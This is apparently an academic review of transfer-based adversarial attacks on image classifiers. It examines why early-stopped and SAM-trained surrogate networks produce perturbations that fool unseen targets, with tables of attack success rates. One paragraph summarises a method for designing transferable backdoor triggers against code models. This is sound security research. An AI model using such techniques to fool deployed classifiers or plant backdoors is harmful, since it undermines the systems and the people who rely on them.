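|---|---|---|---|---|---|
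| Early | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Late | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Here the network starts with mostly robust features, loses half of them and ends with more non-robust than robust ones, just as Benz and colleagues describe. But transfer falls against both targets because the specific part comes to dominate the gradient. Without that part, the cosine with the non-robust target would have risen from 0.45 to 0.8, and the curves would have crossed.

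Networks may learn robust features first even if this isn't why early checkpoints transfer better. The X-shaped prediction depends on the additional assumption that training only trades one kind of shared feature for the other. The parallel declines are evidence against that assumption but not against the order of learning, which Benz and colleagues measured on their conflicting-features dataset without any transfer attack.

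The strength of the claim varies between versions. In the April 2023 abstract, Gubri and colleagues introduced their account of early stopping with "We demonstrate". In the abstract of the February 2024 revision, they write that they "tend to refute" the earlier hypothesis, although the body of the revised paper still rejects it outright. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because none of the surrogates in these experiments was trained on purely non-robust data.

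### Whether very non-robust features escape the test

Zhang, Cho and colleagues attributed the decline in transfer only to the most brittle features, the "very non-robust" ones. In the model, these features would make up the specific part of the gradient. If late training adds brittle features that few other networks share, transfer should decline against every target, whatever that target learned from. This version of the hypothesis therefore does not predict an X-shaped pattern, and the second experiment does not rule it out.

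The datasets also use a different threshold for robustness than the hypothesis does. In the thesis, Gubri says the hypothesis concerns "slightly" robust features, which withstand only tiny perturbations. To train a slightly robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, Gubri and colleagues used perturbations with a length (L2 norm) of at most 0.025, while the attack on the robust-dataset network mentioned above allowed up to 0.25. A feature that withstands perturbations of 0.025 but not 0.25 is slightly robust, yet counts as non-robust in a test at 0.25. The random-label target could have many such features, and an early checkpoint that also has many of them would attack it well.

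A sharper test would need a target whose useful features all fail under a tiny perturbation. One could try to make a random-label dataset with a perturbation budget of 0.025 instead of the usual one, though networks may not be able to learn anything from it. Early checkpoints should then lose their advantage if they lack such features and the features are common to different networks. If the features are specific to one network, this test would not separate brittleness from specificity.

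The first experiment is harder to reconcile with this version of the explanation. A surrogate trained on the robust dataset should have few very non-robust features to learn, but its transfer declined as well. It might still become sensitive to small details by fitting individual training images. That sensitivity would not be a non-robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which requires a feature to correlate with the label. This explanation would attribute the decline to overfitting and would not depend on the distinction between robust and non-robust features.

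There is good independent evidence that filtering out brittle features helps. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon found in *Uncovering Universal Features* that targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should predict, transferred much better from surrogates trained to resist only small perturbations. This held even between convolutional networks and transformers, which process images very differently. These results show that slightly robust models make good surrogates, but not that early checkpoints are good for the same reason.

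Gubri and colleagues' per-target results allow a rough comparison of the two. If a surrogate transfers well because it relies on more robust features, it should do comparatively badly with small budgets, which hardly change those features, and better with large ones. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the nine CIFAR-10 targets with results at all three budgets.

| Budget | Fully trained | Early checkpoint (epoch 54) | Slightly adversarially trained |
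|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| 4/255 | 57.4 | 71.0 | 63.7 |
| 8/255 | 84.4 | 96.1 | 95.2 |

As expected, the slightly adversarially trained surrogate is 7 points worse than the fully trained one at 2/255 and almost 11 points better at 8/255. The early checkpoint also gains more at the larger budgets, which gives the feature explanation some support. But unlike the adversarially trained surrogate, it is already ahead at 2/255, so at least part of its advantage probably has another source. The comparison is loose because adversarial training changes more than the mix of features. Gubri and colleagues note that it also leads to flatter minima. A more stable input gradient could produce the same dependence on the budget, since a larger perturbation takes the image further from the point where the attack began.

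Later work on checkpoints has moved away from the distinction between robust and non-robust features. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) attacks several checkpoints from one training run together, using a measure based on accuracy gaps to help choose them. It attributes the checkpoints' advantage over an ensemble of separate models to their overfitting less and capturing more of what the task itself requires. With surrogates trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, the method reached an average success rate of 98.4%.

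Overfitting is consistent with the results of both dataset-swap experiments, since a network can overfit robust as well as non-robust data, and what it learns by overfitting is of little use against any target. But this explanation is very general, and it does not explain why transfer peaks around epochs 50 and 100, when a network might be expected to overfit gradually.

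## Why transfer peaks after the learning-rate drop

Gubri and colleagues found that, with the ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogate, the success rate on each of the ten targets peaks between epochs 51 and 55. This is one to five epochs after the first learning-rate drop and about a third of the way through training.

Their ImageNet surrogate, with drops at epochs 30 and 60 of 90, shows a similar but less clear pattern. For eight of the ten targets, the best epoch comes just after the first drop (31 or 35) or just after the second (62 or 67). The success rate against the other two, both vision transformers, levels off after the second drop. A peak would be hard to see there anyway, because with a budget of 4/255 the fully trained surrogate fooled these two networks on only 18 and 33 of 1,000 images.

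### Moving the drop

Gubri and colleagues tested whether transfer peaks after fifty epochs because of the learning-rate drop or because a ResNet-50 needs that long to learn whatever transfers. They trained CIFAR-10 surrogates with a single drop, from 0.1 to 0.01, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, and another surrogate with a constant rate of 0.1. Transfer peaked right after the drop in all five cases. The peaks were similar in size except for a smaller one at epoch 25, when the network had not yet finished its initial convergence. With a constant rate, transfer reached a plateau. The results were the same for each target separately.

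So the learning-rate drop determines when transfer peaks, and the number of epochs matters little once the network has converged. "Early stopping" is a slightly misleading name, because a surrogate whose learning rate drops at epoch 125 transfers best when training is more than four-fifths complete. The surrogate's schedule also doesn't need to match the target's, since the peak moved with the surrogate's drop while the targets stayed the same.

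The constant-rate run also means that the rival explanations must include the learning rate. That network saw every training image as often as the standard surrogate did, yet its transfer did not decline. Long training is therefore harmless at a rate of 0.1, and the decline needs a low rate. If overfitting causes the decline, it must be a kind of overfitting that a high learning rate prevents. Likewise, a shift towards non-robust features could begin only after the drop, whether the drop came at epoch 50 or at epoch 125. Both explanations are still possible, since large, noisy steps could well stop a network from fitting fine detail.

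### Sharpness before and after the drop

Gubri and colleagues attribute the peak to lower sharpness. In their three training runs on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian both fell abruptly after each learning-rate drop, just as transfer peaked. Sharpness then rose slowly again while transfer declined. The two measures can disagree, so their agreement gives the explanation some support.

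In one explanation, the loss surface is like a valley. At the high learning rate, the weights bounce between the walls, well above the floor, and transfer stays level. After the rate drops, the weights descend, and the surrogate's attacks transfer best soon afterwards. With further training, the weights sink into a deep, narrow hole in the valley floor, where the training loss is lower but the network's representation is too specific for attacks to transfer well.

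To test the first part of this picture, Gubri and colleagues used the α-quantity, a measure from Cockpit, a debugging tool for neural network training. Cockpit fits a parabola to the loss along the direction of a training step. An α near zero means the step landed close to the lowest point, and a positive α means it overshot. The researchers computed α at every fourth step in the five epochs before the first learning-rate drop and the five after it. The average was higher before the drop (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). It was also higher before the second drop than after it, but the evidence was much weaker (p = 0.004), although sharpness fell and transfer peaked there too.

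This test is less informative than one would expect from its p-values. If a step covers 120% of the distance to the lowest point in its direction, a step a tenth as long from the same place covers 12%. Cutting the learning rate therefore lowers α almost automatically, whatever the shape of the valley. The test also compares only two averages, so it does not show that steps before the drop usually overshot.

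Overshooting can also have two different causes, which Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) distinguish in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*. Weights can wobble around a minimum because each batch gives a slightly different gradient, which happens even where the loss is flat. They can also bounce because the valley is too steep for the step size. Raising the learning rate a little or shrinking the batch shows which cause is present, because a noise-driven wobble gets wider and settles again, while a curvature-driven one makes the loss spike. The high learning rate can keep the weights out of sharp regions, as in the valley picture, only if curvature drives the overshooting, and α cannot distinguish the two causes.

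### What else changes at the drop

The experiments with shifted drops test how the learning rate affects transfer, but they don't test the effect of sharpness, which Gubri and colleagues measured only under the standard schedule. The drop could improve transfer by changing sharpness, or sharpness could be just one more thing the drop changes, along with training loss, accuracy, confidence and gradient noise.

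A surrogate could improve after the learning-rate drop because its weights fluctuate less, even if the minimum is no flatter. In a one-dimensional valley with a curvature of 1, where random noise with a variance of 1 is added to every gradient, the weight's distance from the minimum has a variance of η/(2 − η), where η is the learning rate. That variance is 0.053 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.005 at 0.01. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore reduces the average excess loss about tenfold, while the curvature does not change.

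Confidence is a more difficult alternative explanation, because it can lower the measured sharpness by itself. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports that with cross-entropy loss, sharpness typically falls at the end of training. It explains that the second derivative of this loss is small when the network separates the correct class from the others by a wide margin. With two classes, the second derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, and the curvature in weight space is roughly p(1 − p) times the squared response of the network's score to its weights. Suppose that after the drop, p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the squared response doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. The curvature falls from 90 to about 20, even though the score has become more sensitive to the weights.

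To the extent that the Hessian curves fall because of rising confidence, the fall would do little to help an attacker, so it doesn't explain the peak in transfer. With two classes, the input gradient of the loss is the gradient of the score multiplied by a factor that depends on p. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so this factor doesn't change the perturbation. With ten classes, confidence can also change how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, but there is no obvious reason why that should help transfer.

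Confidence alone does not explain the slow rise that follows, because a network normally becomes more confident as its training loss falls. Something else must push the curvature up, possibly the network's sensitivity to its weights. Cohen and colleagues found that a related quantity, the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, kept rising while the Hessian's largest eigenvalue fell. Shrinking weights could also contribute. If a layer is followed by batch normalization, halving its weights leaves the network's output unchanged but quadruples the curvature with respect to those weights. Gubri and colleagues train with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Plotting the size of the weights next to the Hessian curves would show how much of the rise comes from shrinking weights.

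Transfer may rise and fall for different reasons. The surrogate might transfer better right after the learning-rate drop because it has become more accurate, and worse later because it has become too specialized. Sharpness could explain both changes, which is a reason to investigate it, but seeing sharpness and transfer mirror each other under a single schedule doesn't establish that explanation.

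### The edge of stability

Researchers have separately studied how the learning rate controls sharpness, starting with gradient descent on the full training set. As with the toy minimum A, the weights swing ever more widely if the curvature is too high for the learning rate η. On a quadratic loss, this happens when the curvature exceeds 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue of real networks tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then stays at or just above that value. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability.

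Training tends strongly to increase sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a method that approximates infinitely small steps, sharpness rose from about 6 to more than 2,200. A high learning rate keeps it far below that. In another run, they started with a learning rate that set the sharpness threshold at 200, then cut the rate to raise the threshold to 300. Sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only when it reached 300.

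That is the opposite of the abrupt fall in Gubri and colleagues' curves. The two experiments differ in several ways, though, and Cohen and colleagues say that their rule strictly holds only for full-batch training. Andreyev and Beneventano found that in mini-batch training, what they call batch sharpness settles at 2/η. This is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. The largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian usually settles lower, and smaller batches reduce it further. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) derive a formula in which the gap between that eigenvalue and 2/η grows in proportion to the step size and to the variance of the gradient noise in the sharpest direction.

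Momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one, changes the limit again. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − β)/η with small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η with large ones, where β is the momentum. Much ordinary CIFAR-10 training takes place in the wide transition between the two. Gubri and colleagues used a momentum of 0.9 and batches of 128 images, which gives the following levels for their schedule.

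| Part of training | Learning rate | Small-batch level | Large-batch level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to epoch 50 | 0.1 | 2 | 38 |
| Epochs 50 to 100 | 0.01 | 20 | 380 |
| After epoch 100 | 0.001 | 200 | 3,800 |

Each drop in the learning rate raises the limit on sharpness tenfold, and on Liao and colleagues' formula it also narrows the gap between sharpness and the limit if the other quantities stay the same. Sharpness should therefore increase after a drop. This agrees well with the slow rise in the Hessian curves, and it would also explain why little changes at a constant rate, where the limit is fixed. If sharpness does harm transfer, the edge of stability would explain the decline after the peak, because the low rate no longer keeps the weights out of sharp regions.

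It does not explain the sudden fall in sharpness at the learning-rate drop, which coincides with the peak in transfer. Greater confidence may explain that fall. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues trained their networks with squared error, whose second derivative with respect to the network's output is constant, so greater confidence cannot flatten it. One could test whether the fall causes the peak by training surrogates with squared error and the usual learning-rate drops. If transfer still peaked but sharpness no longer fell, the fall could not be the cause.

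None of this research shows that sharp networks are worse surrogates. Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness affects how well a network does on new images, let alone how well its adversarial examples transfer.

### Choosing the epoch without querying the target

To find the peak, Gubri and colleagues computed perturbations at every epoch of the surrogate's training, using 1,000 images held out from the final evaluation, and measured the success rate on separate validation targets. On CIFAR-10, these targets were nine networks, including ResNets, DenseNets, VGGs and an MLP-Mixer. They selected epoch 54 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 66 on ImageNet. Gubri's thesis also reports results on nine CIFAR-10 test targets, for which the best average came at epoch 53, one epoch earlier than the selected checkpoint.

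The attacker needs saved checkpoints, some images with known labels and a varied collection of other classifiers. Pretrained ImageNet classifiers are easy to download, but for a private dataset the attacker would have to train them, which could take far more compute than training the surrogate. The shifted-drop runs suggest a rule for CIFAR-10 that takes less work: let the network converge, cut the learning rate tenfold and stop within about five epochs. The rule is less reliable on ImageNet, where the best checkpoint follows the first drop for some targets and the second for others. It also doesn't carry over directly to schedules that lower the rate smoothly, because no single epoch marks the drop. Validation targets are the safer guide for those schedules.

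## Training for flatness: SAM with a large neighborhood

If transfer declines because the weights move into sharp regions of the loss surface, an attacker could train the surrogate to avoid those regions instead of stopping early. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method with this aim. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to make classifiers more accurate on new images. Gubri and colleagues later used it to train surrogates. Their experiments test the sharpness explanation more directly than a learning-rate drop does, because they keep the learning-rate schedule the same and change only the rule for each training step.

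### The two-step update

Ordinary training lowers the loss L(w) at the current weights. SAM lowers the worst loss within a ball of radius ρ around them:

min over w of [ max L(w + e), over all shifts e of length at most ρ ]

This worst loss is the loss at w plus the rise that Keskar and colleagues used to measure sharpness, so SAM can lower it by reducing the loss at w or by flattening the surface around w. Foret and colleagues motivate the objective by proving that, with high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most the worst training loss in the ball plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ. In practice, they replace that term with weight decay.

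Nobody can search a ball with millions of dimensions exactly, so SAM approximates the worst point. For a small shift, L(w + e) is about L(w) + e · ∇L(w), which is largest when e points along the gradient and has the full length ρ:

e = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

Training then needs the gradient of L(w + e) with respect to w. Since e itself depends on w, the chain rule gives an extra term that involves the Hessian. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save computation, and in an initial experiment, keeping it actually made the results worse. What is left is the ordinary gradient at the shifted weights:

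w ← w − η · ∇L(w + e)

Each SAM update moves to a nearby point with a higher loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes two forward and backward passes instead of one, so SAM needs about twice as much compute as ordinary training.

The loss L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²) illustrates what ρ does. It is ten times as curved along w₁ as along w₂. At the starting weights (0.1, 1), the gradient (10w₁, w₂) is (1, 1), so an ordinary step moves equally far in both directions. The last column shows the weights after one step with learning rate η = 0.01.

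| Training | Where it takes the gradient | Gradient there | Weights after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.090, 0.990) |
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | (0.135, 1.035) | (1.35, 1.04) | (0.086, 0.990) |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | (0.312, 1.212) | (3.12, 1.21) | (0.069, 0.988) |

On a quadratic loss, SAM multiplies the gradient along an axis of curvature λ by 1 + ρλ/‖∇L‖. With ρ = 0.3, this triples the step along the sharp direction and lengthens the step along the flat direction by a fifth.

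Near a minimum the gradient shrinks, but the shift still has length ρ, so the multiplier grows. In a one-dimensional valley with curvature λ, the weight ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum, landing ηλρ/(2 − ηλ) away from it each time. The jumps are wider in a sharper valley and with a larger ρ. In a simple bowl they only keep the weight moving, but on a real network's loss surface they could carry the weights out of a narrow valley and into a wider one.

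The radius also affects which minimum SAM favors. Zhuang, Gong and colleagues point out in *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* (2022) that a sharp minimum can have a lower worst loss than a flat one if the loss at its center is low enough. In the toy example from the first section, the largest curvatures of minima A and B are 40 and 24. If the loss at the bottom of B were 0.1 instead of 0, the worst loss with ρ = 0.05 would be 0.05 around A and 0.13 around B, so SAM would favor A, the sharper minimum. With ρ = 0.3, the worst losses would be 1.8 and 1.18, so SAM would favor B. A larger radius therefore gives flatness more weight relative to a low training loss, which might also make the network less accurate.

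### Variants of SAM

Several variants of SAM change the shape of the ball, the direction of the step or the amount of computation per update. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) scales the ball to the weights, so a large weight can move further than a small one. It assigns the same sharpness to the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the toy network from the first section, because the weight of 10 can move ten times as far as a weight of 1, and the weight of 0.1 can move a tenth as far.

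GSAM (Zhuang et al.) also reduces the gap between the worst loss in the ball and the loss at its center. It splits the ordinary gradient into parts parallel and perpendicular to SAM's gradient, and takes a small step up the perpendicular part. To first order, this narrows the gap without changing the worst loss. AGSAM combines GSAM with the scaled ball of ASAM.

LookSAM saves computation by calculating the extra SAM gradient only every fifth update. WASAM averages the weights of checkpoints from a SAM run, as SWA does for an ordinary run.

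### Tuning the radius for transfer

Gubri and colleagues first trained surrogates with SAM at the usual radius of 0.05 and attacked ten targets on each dataset. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 surrogate reached an average success rate of 18.7%, compared with 13.3% for a fully trained SGD surrogate and 14.5% for the best SGD checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 surrogate reached 77.3%, compared with 56.6% for full SGD training and 67.7% for the best checkpoint. SAM therefore beat early stopping on both datasets. The other SAM variants also beat early stopping at their usual radii.

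The researchers then tuned the radius for transfer on CIFAR-10, using their validation targets. For SAM and every variant they tuned, the best radius was larger than the usual one. The main text gives 0.3 as the best value for SAM, but the appendix lists 0.4 for the same surrogate. The best values were 0.2 for GSAM and 0.3 for LookSAM. ASAM and AGSAM use a different scale, on which the usual radius is 0.5, and the best values were 3 for ASAM and 4 for AGSAM.

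Gubri and colleagues call these radii unusually large. Foret and colleagues had tried values up to 0.5 when they tuned SAM for accuracy, so 0.3 was within the range already tested. However, they recommended 0.05 as a default and used it for ImageNet. The transfer experiments on ImageNet reuse the radii tuned on CIFAR-10, so a radius tuned on ImageNet might work better.

With the large radius, transfer is highest at the end of training, so the attacker no longer has to look for the best epoch. This fits the valley picture from the previous section, in which ordinary training ends in a deep, narrow hole. SAM assigns such a hole a higher loss than ordinary training does, because the hole's steep walls lie inside the ball.

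### Success rates and training costs

The table below compares ResNet-50 surrogates at a budget of 4/255. Success rates are percentages averaged over ten targets, and compute is the number of forward and backward passes relative to full SGD training.

| Surrogate training | ImageNet success | CIFAR-10 success | ImageNet cost | CIFAR-10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGD | 17.81 | 56.06 | 1 | 1 |
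| Early-stopped SGD | 19.97 | 70.16 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| SWA | 20.83 | 60.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.74 | 62.45 | 4 | 8 |
| Large-ρ LookSAM | 34.92 | 77.49 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Large-ρ SAM | 48.75 | 85.50 | 2 | 2 |
| Large-ρ AGSAM | 53.14 | 85.72 | 2 | 2 |

On ImageNet, early stopping gains only about two points over full training, while large-ρ SAM gains 31. On CIFAR-10, early stopping gains 14 points and large-ρ SAM gains 29. The difference between SAM and AGSAM on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much. It is smaller than the discrepancy between the paper's two figures for early stopping on that dataset, which are 67.7% in the text and 70.16% in the table.

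The amounts of computation in the table don't include the search for the best epoch or radius. The radius tuned on CIFAR-10 worked well on ImageNet, so an attacker who uses SAM may be able to reuse a published value.

LookSAM needs the least compute of the SAM methods, but a larger radius helped it very little. Gubri and colleagues suggest that a large radius may need more frequent updates of the SAM gradient. LookSAM was also unstable at the start of their training runs, so they used the full SAM update for the first three epochs. This raised its compute slightly above the 1.2 passes per step that one extra gradient every five steps would require.

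Doubling the length of ordinary training would also double the compute, but it is unlikely to match SAM's transfer. At a low learning rate, the extra epochs tend to make transfer worse.

At an attack budget of 2/255, slight adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 surrogate worse, as the feature explanation predicts, but large-ρ SAM made it much better. With large-ρ SAM, the average success rate over nine targets was 47.5% at 2/255, 86.3% at 4/255 and 99.0% at 8/255, which is 21, 29 and 15 points higher than with full training. A shift toward robust features would not explain such a large gain at the smallest budget.

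The two methods also help most against different ImageNet targets. The table shows success rates (%) at 4/255, averaged over groups of similar architectures.

| Targets | Full SGD | Slight adversarial training | Large-ρ SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four networks of the ResNet family | 30.4 | 67.3 | 75.6 |
| VGG19 | 16.2 | 48.1 | 58.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 16.4 | 59.0 | 55.6 |
| Two Inception networks | 8.9 | 44.4 | 29.2 |
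| Two vision transformers | 2.6 | 17.1 | 6.1 |

SAM multiplies the success rate by 2.4 to 3.6 in every group. But the fully trained surrogate almost never fools the transformers, so the SAM surrogate still fails against them on most images. Slight adversarial training helps much more against these dissimilar architectures. Large-ρ SAM is therefore a good choice when the target probably resembles the surrogate, but it is weak against other targets, which is not apparent from its average success rate.

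### Accuracy and weight decay as explanations

SAM was designed to make networks more accurate, but on ImageNet, higher accuracy does not explain why its surrogates transfer better. An ordinary ResNet-18 had a test accuracy of 69.84%. SAM raised it to 70.29% with the usual radius but lowered it to 67.89% with the large one, even though the large radius gave the better surrogate. A ResNet-50 trained with large-ρ SAM was also less accurate than one trained with full SGD (74.5% versus 75.7%), yet its attack success rate was almost three times as high.

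The results on CIFAR-10 are more mixed. Large-ρ SAM was about as accurate as SGD (94.6% and 94.5%) and less accurate than SAM with the usual radius (95.3%), but the large radius made the adaptive variants slightly more accurate. It raised AGSAM's accuracy from 95.3% to 95.9%, the highest of the CIFAR-10 surrogates compared, and large-ρ AGSAM also had the highest success rate in the table above. Higher accuracy could explain that success rate, but on ImageNet, large-ρ AGSAM gave the ResNet-18 its lowest accuracy (67.8%) and still produced the best ResNet-50 surrogate.

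Gubri and colleagues also considered whether any strong regularization would help. Regularization restricts a network during training so that it fits the training data less closely. They trained CIFAR-10 surrogates of three sizes (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) with seven values of weight decay, a common form of regularization, from 0.000005 to 0.005. For the two larger networks, transfer was best at 0.0005, the value used for the targets. The ResNet-18 did better with less weight decay, which they think may let a small network imitate larger targets more closely.

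This shows that stronger regularization does not always make a better surrogate. It also suggests that matching the target's training may matter, since the best value for the larger surrogates was the one used to train the targets. Matching can't explain the benefit of SAM on CIFAR-10, however, because the targets there were trained with ordinary SGD, so matching would have favored SGD surrogates.

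However, weight decay is not very representative of regularizers in general. By shrinking the weights before a batch normalization layer, it could even increase measured sharpness, as the previous section explained, while SAM reduces it. The experiment is good evidence that weight decay can't replace SAM, but other regularizers, such as dropout or stronger data augmentation, might behave differently.

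### Sharpness and overfitting at larger radii

If flatness explains the gain, surrogates trained with a larger ρ should be flatter as well as more transferable. Gubri and colleagues tuned ρ and measured transfer, but they report Hessian measurements only for the SGD surrogate, so their results do not show how sharpness changed as ρ grew from 0.05 to 0.3. They inferred that sharpness fell, since SAM is supposed to find flatter minima.

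Foret and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization and found that the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM. The SAM surrogates were therefore probably flatter than the SGD surrogate. But we can't infer from this how much flatness the larger radius added, and the toy example with minima A and B shows that a low worst loss does not guarantee low curvature.

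SAM also chooses its shift separately for each batch of images, so it lowers the worst loss in the neighborhood for each small group, while the Hessian measurements use one fixed set of a thousand images. Foret and colleagues found that SAM produced more accurate networks when it computed the shift on smaller groups, and that sharpness measured on smaller groups better predicted how well networks would do on new images. A Hessian averaged over many images could therefore miss part of what SAM changes.

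The choice of sharpness measure also matters because SAM may change the scale of the weights. Kwon and colleagues found that, across networks trained with different settings, the gap between training loss and loss on new data had a rank correlation of 0.636 with sharpness in a scaled ball, but only 0.174 with sharpness in an ordinary ball. One could measure both kinds of sharpness for surrogates at every value of ρ, along with the Hessian and the success rate. If transfer kept improving after all the sharpness measures had leveled off, the large radius would have to help in some other way.

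One such possibility is that SAM reduces overfitting. Foret and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 40% of the training labels. The network reached 68.8% accuracy on correctly labeled test images with SGD and 93.4% with SAM. A network can learn random labels only by memorizing individual images, so SAM evidently makes memorization much less damaging. SAM also benefited from longer training. When they doubled ImageNet training from 200 to 400 epochs, the error of a ResNet-101 rose from 20.9% to 22.3% with ordinary training but fell from 19.4% to 19.0% with SAM.

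The overfitting explanation and the valley picture therefore both predict that a SAM surrogate will not lose transfer late in training. The weight-decay experiment weakens the overfitting explanation only slightly, because weight decay may be much worse than SAM at preventing memorization. A more direct test would compare surrogates with the same sharpness but different amounts of memorization, though such pairs may be hard to produce.

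### Perturbations specific to one network

More recent work helps clarify what SAM removes from a network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked how many of the perturbations that fool a network exploit weaknesses found only in that network. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with SAM at ρ = 0.3, the same architecture and radius as in the surrogate experiments.

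For every attacked network, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights. They measured how much the perturbation changed the average prediction of these four, then divided that change by the typical difference in average prediction between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changed the average prediction about as much as replacing the image with one of the other class would. A score near 0 means that the average prediction hardly changed, and the researchers call such a perturbation an adversarial bug.

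With a budget of 3/255, the share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.05 was 32.3% on the SGD network and 8.0% on the SAM network. At 1/255, the shares were 51.4% and 9.2%. At 8/255, almost none scored that low on either network, since the larger budget let the attack change features that all the networks used. SAM did not make those shared features more robust.

This suggests that SAM could improve a surrogate by shrinking the part of its gradient that is specific to that network. In the gradient model from the section on robust and non-robust datasets, this part is useless against any target, so shrinking it should improve transfer even if the balance between robust and non-robust features stays the same. A smaller network-specific part would also explain why large-ρ SAM helps at small budgets, where Crawford and colleagues found the most network-specific perturbations.

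However, the experiment doesn't reproduce a transfer attack. The four comparison networks had the same architecture as the attacked one, and it compared SAM networks with other SAM networks. SAM could make networks more similar to each other without making them more similar to ordinary targets. The attacks also aimed at a chosen wrong class, whereas Gubri and colleagues counted any wrong class as a success. The measurement would be much closer to the surrogate experiments if the comparison networks were trained with SGD and had several different architectures.

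Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around example images as they changed the pixels in random directions. The plots showed a sharp dip around an adversarial bug and a gentler one around a perturbation that other networks responded to. This is consistent with the conjecture in *LGV* that transferable adversarial images lie on broad plateaus in input space, although a few examples can't establish how common the pattern is.

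### Transformers and other kinds of surrogate

Gubri and colleagues trained only ResNet surrogates with SAM, and used transformers only as targets, on ImageNet. They did not test whether SAM would improve a transformer surrogate or help one fool convolutional networks.

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) adapts a pretrained surrogate's weights for about ten steps, which lowers its loss by about 5% and smooths the region in which the attack searches. This improved attacks on transformers in particular. It only indirectly supports training surrogates to be flat, because such a short procedure is very different from training a network with SAM.

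*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) uses a SAM-trained surrogate outside image classification, to design triggers for backdoor attacks on models that process program code. In such an attack, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data and later uses it to control the model's output. The paper argues that flat minima capture more general properties of code, such as its syntax, so triggers found on a flat surrogate should also work on other datasets. This is the same hypothesis as for images, applied to an attack that alters the target's training data.

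Vision transformers trained with several values of ρ would be useful surrogates for testing the hypothesis on images. However, sharpness-aware training can also make transformers much more accurate. Zhuang and colleagues found that GSAM raised the ImageNet accuracy of one vision transformer by 5.4 percentage points over AdamW, a standard optimizer. If the transformer also became a better surrogate, one would have to compare it with an equally accurate transformer trained in the ordinary way before attributing the improvement to flatness.

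## Sampling surrogates from an approximate posterior

Even a surrogate trained with large-ρ SAM is a single network, and part of its gradient is specific to it. Attacking several networks at once reduces this problem, but training each from scratch multiplies the computation required. To reduce this computation, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed using a single training run to approximately sample a set of surrogates from the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. They also gave a theoretical reason why such samples should make good surrogates.

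### The target as a random draw

Training the same architecture twice on the same images gives two different sets of weights, because training starts from random values and takes the images in random order. So an attacker who knows everything else about the target still can't know its weights. Gubri and colleagues therefore treat the target's weights θ as a random draw. Let p(y | x + δ, θ) be the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the true class y of the perturbed image. The best perturbation minimizes the average of this probability over the networks that the target could be:

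minimize E[ p(y | x + δ, θ) ] over all δ within the budget, with θ drawn from p(θ | D)

Here D is the training set and p(θ | D) is the posterior. An ordinary transfer attack replaces the average with the value at the attacker's single θ.

Suppose there are three equally likely targets, and the attacker happens to have trained the first. One perturbation lowers the probability of the true class to 0.01 on that network but leaves it at 0.9 on the other two, for an average of 0.60. Another lowers it to 0.3 on all three. Minimizing the probability on the first network alone selects the first perturbation, while minimizing the average selects the second.

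The average probability that the networks assign to the correct class is only a rough guide to the success rate, though. With two classes and three networks, an adversarial example with correct-class probabilities of 0, 0.51 and 0.51 has an average of 0.34 and fools one network. An example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 has a higher average, 0.37, but fools two.

The argument assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training data, cannot query the target, and has a reasonable prior, meaning a distribution for the weights before seeing any data. For an ordinary network trained on N images with weight decay λ, the penalty on large weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/(Nλ). For the CIFAR-10 targets, with 50,000 images and a weight decay of 0.0001, the variance is 0.2. The CIFAR-10 surrogates did not match this prior exactly because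 they used a weight decay of 0.0003 or 0.0005.

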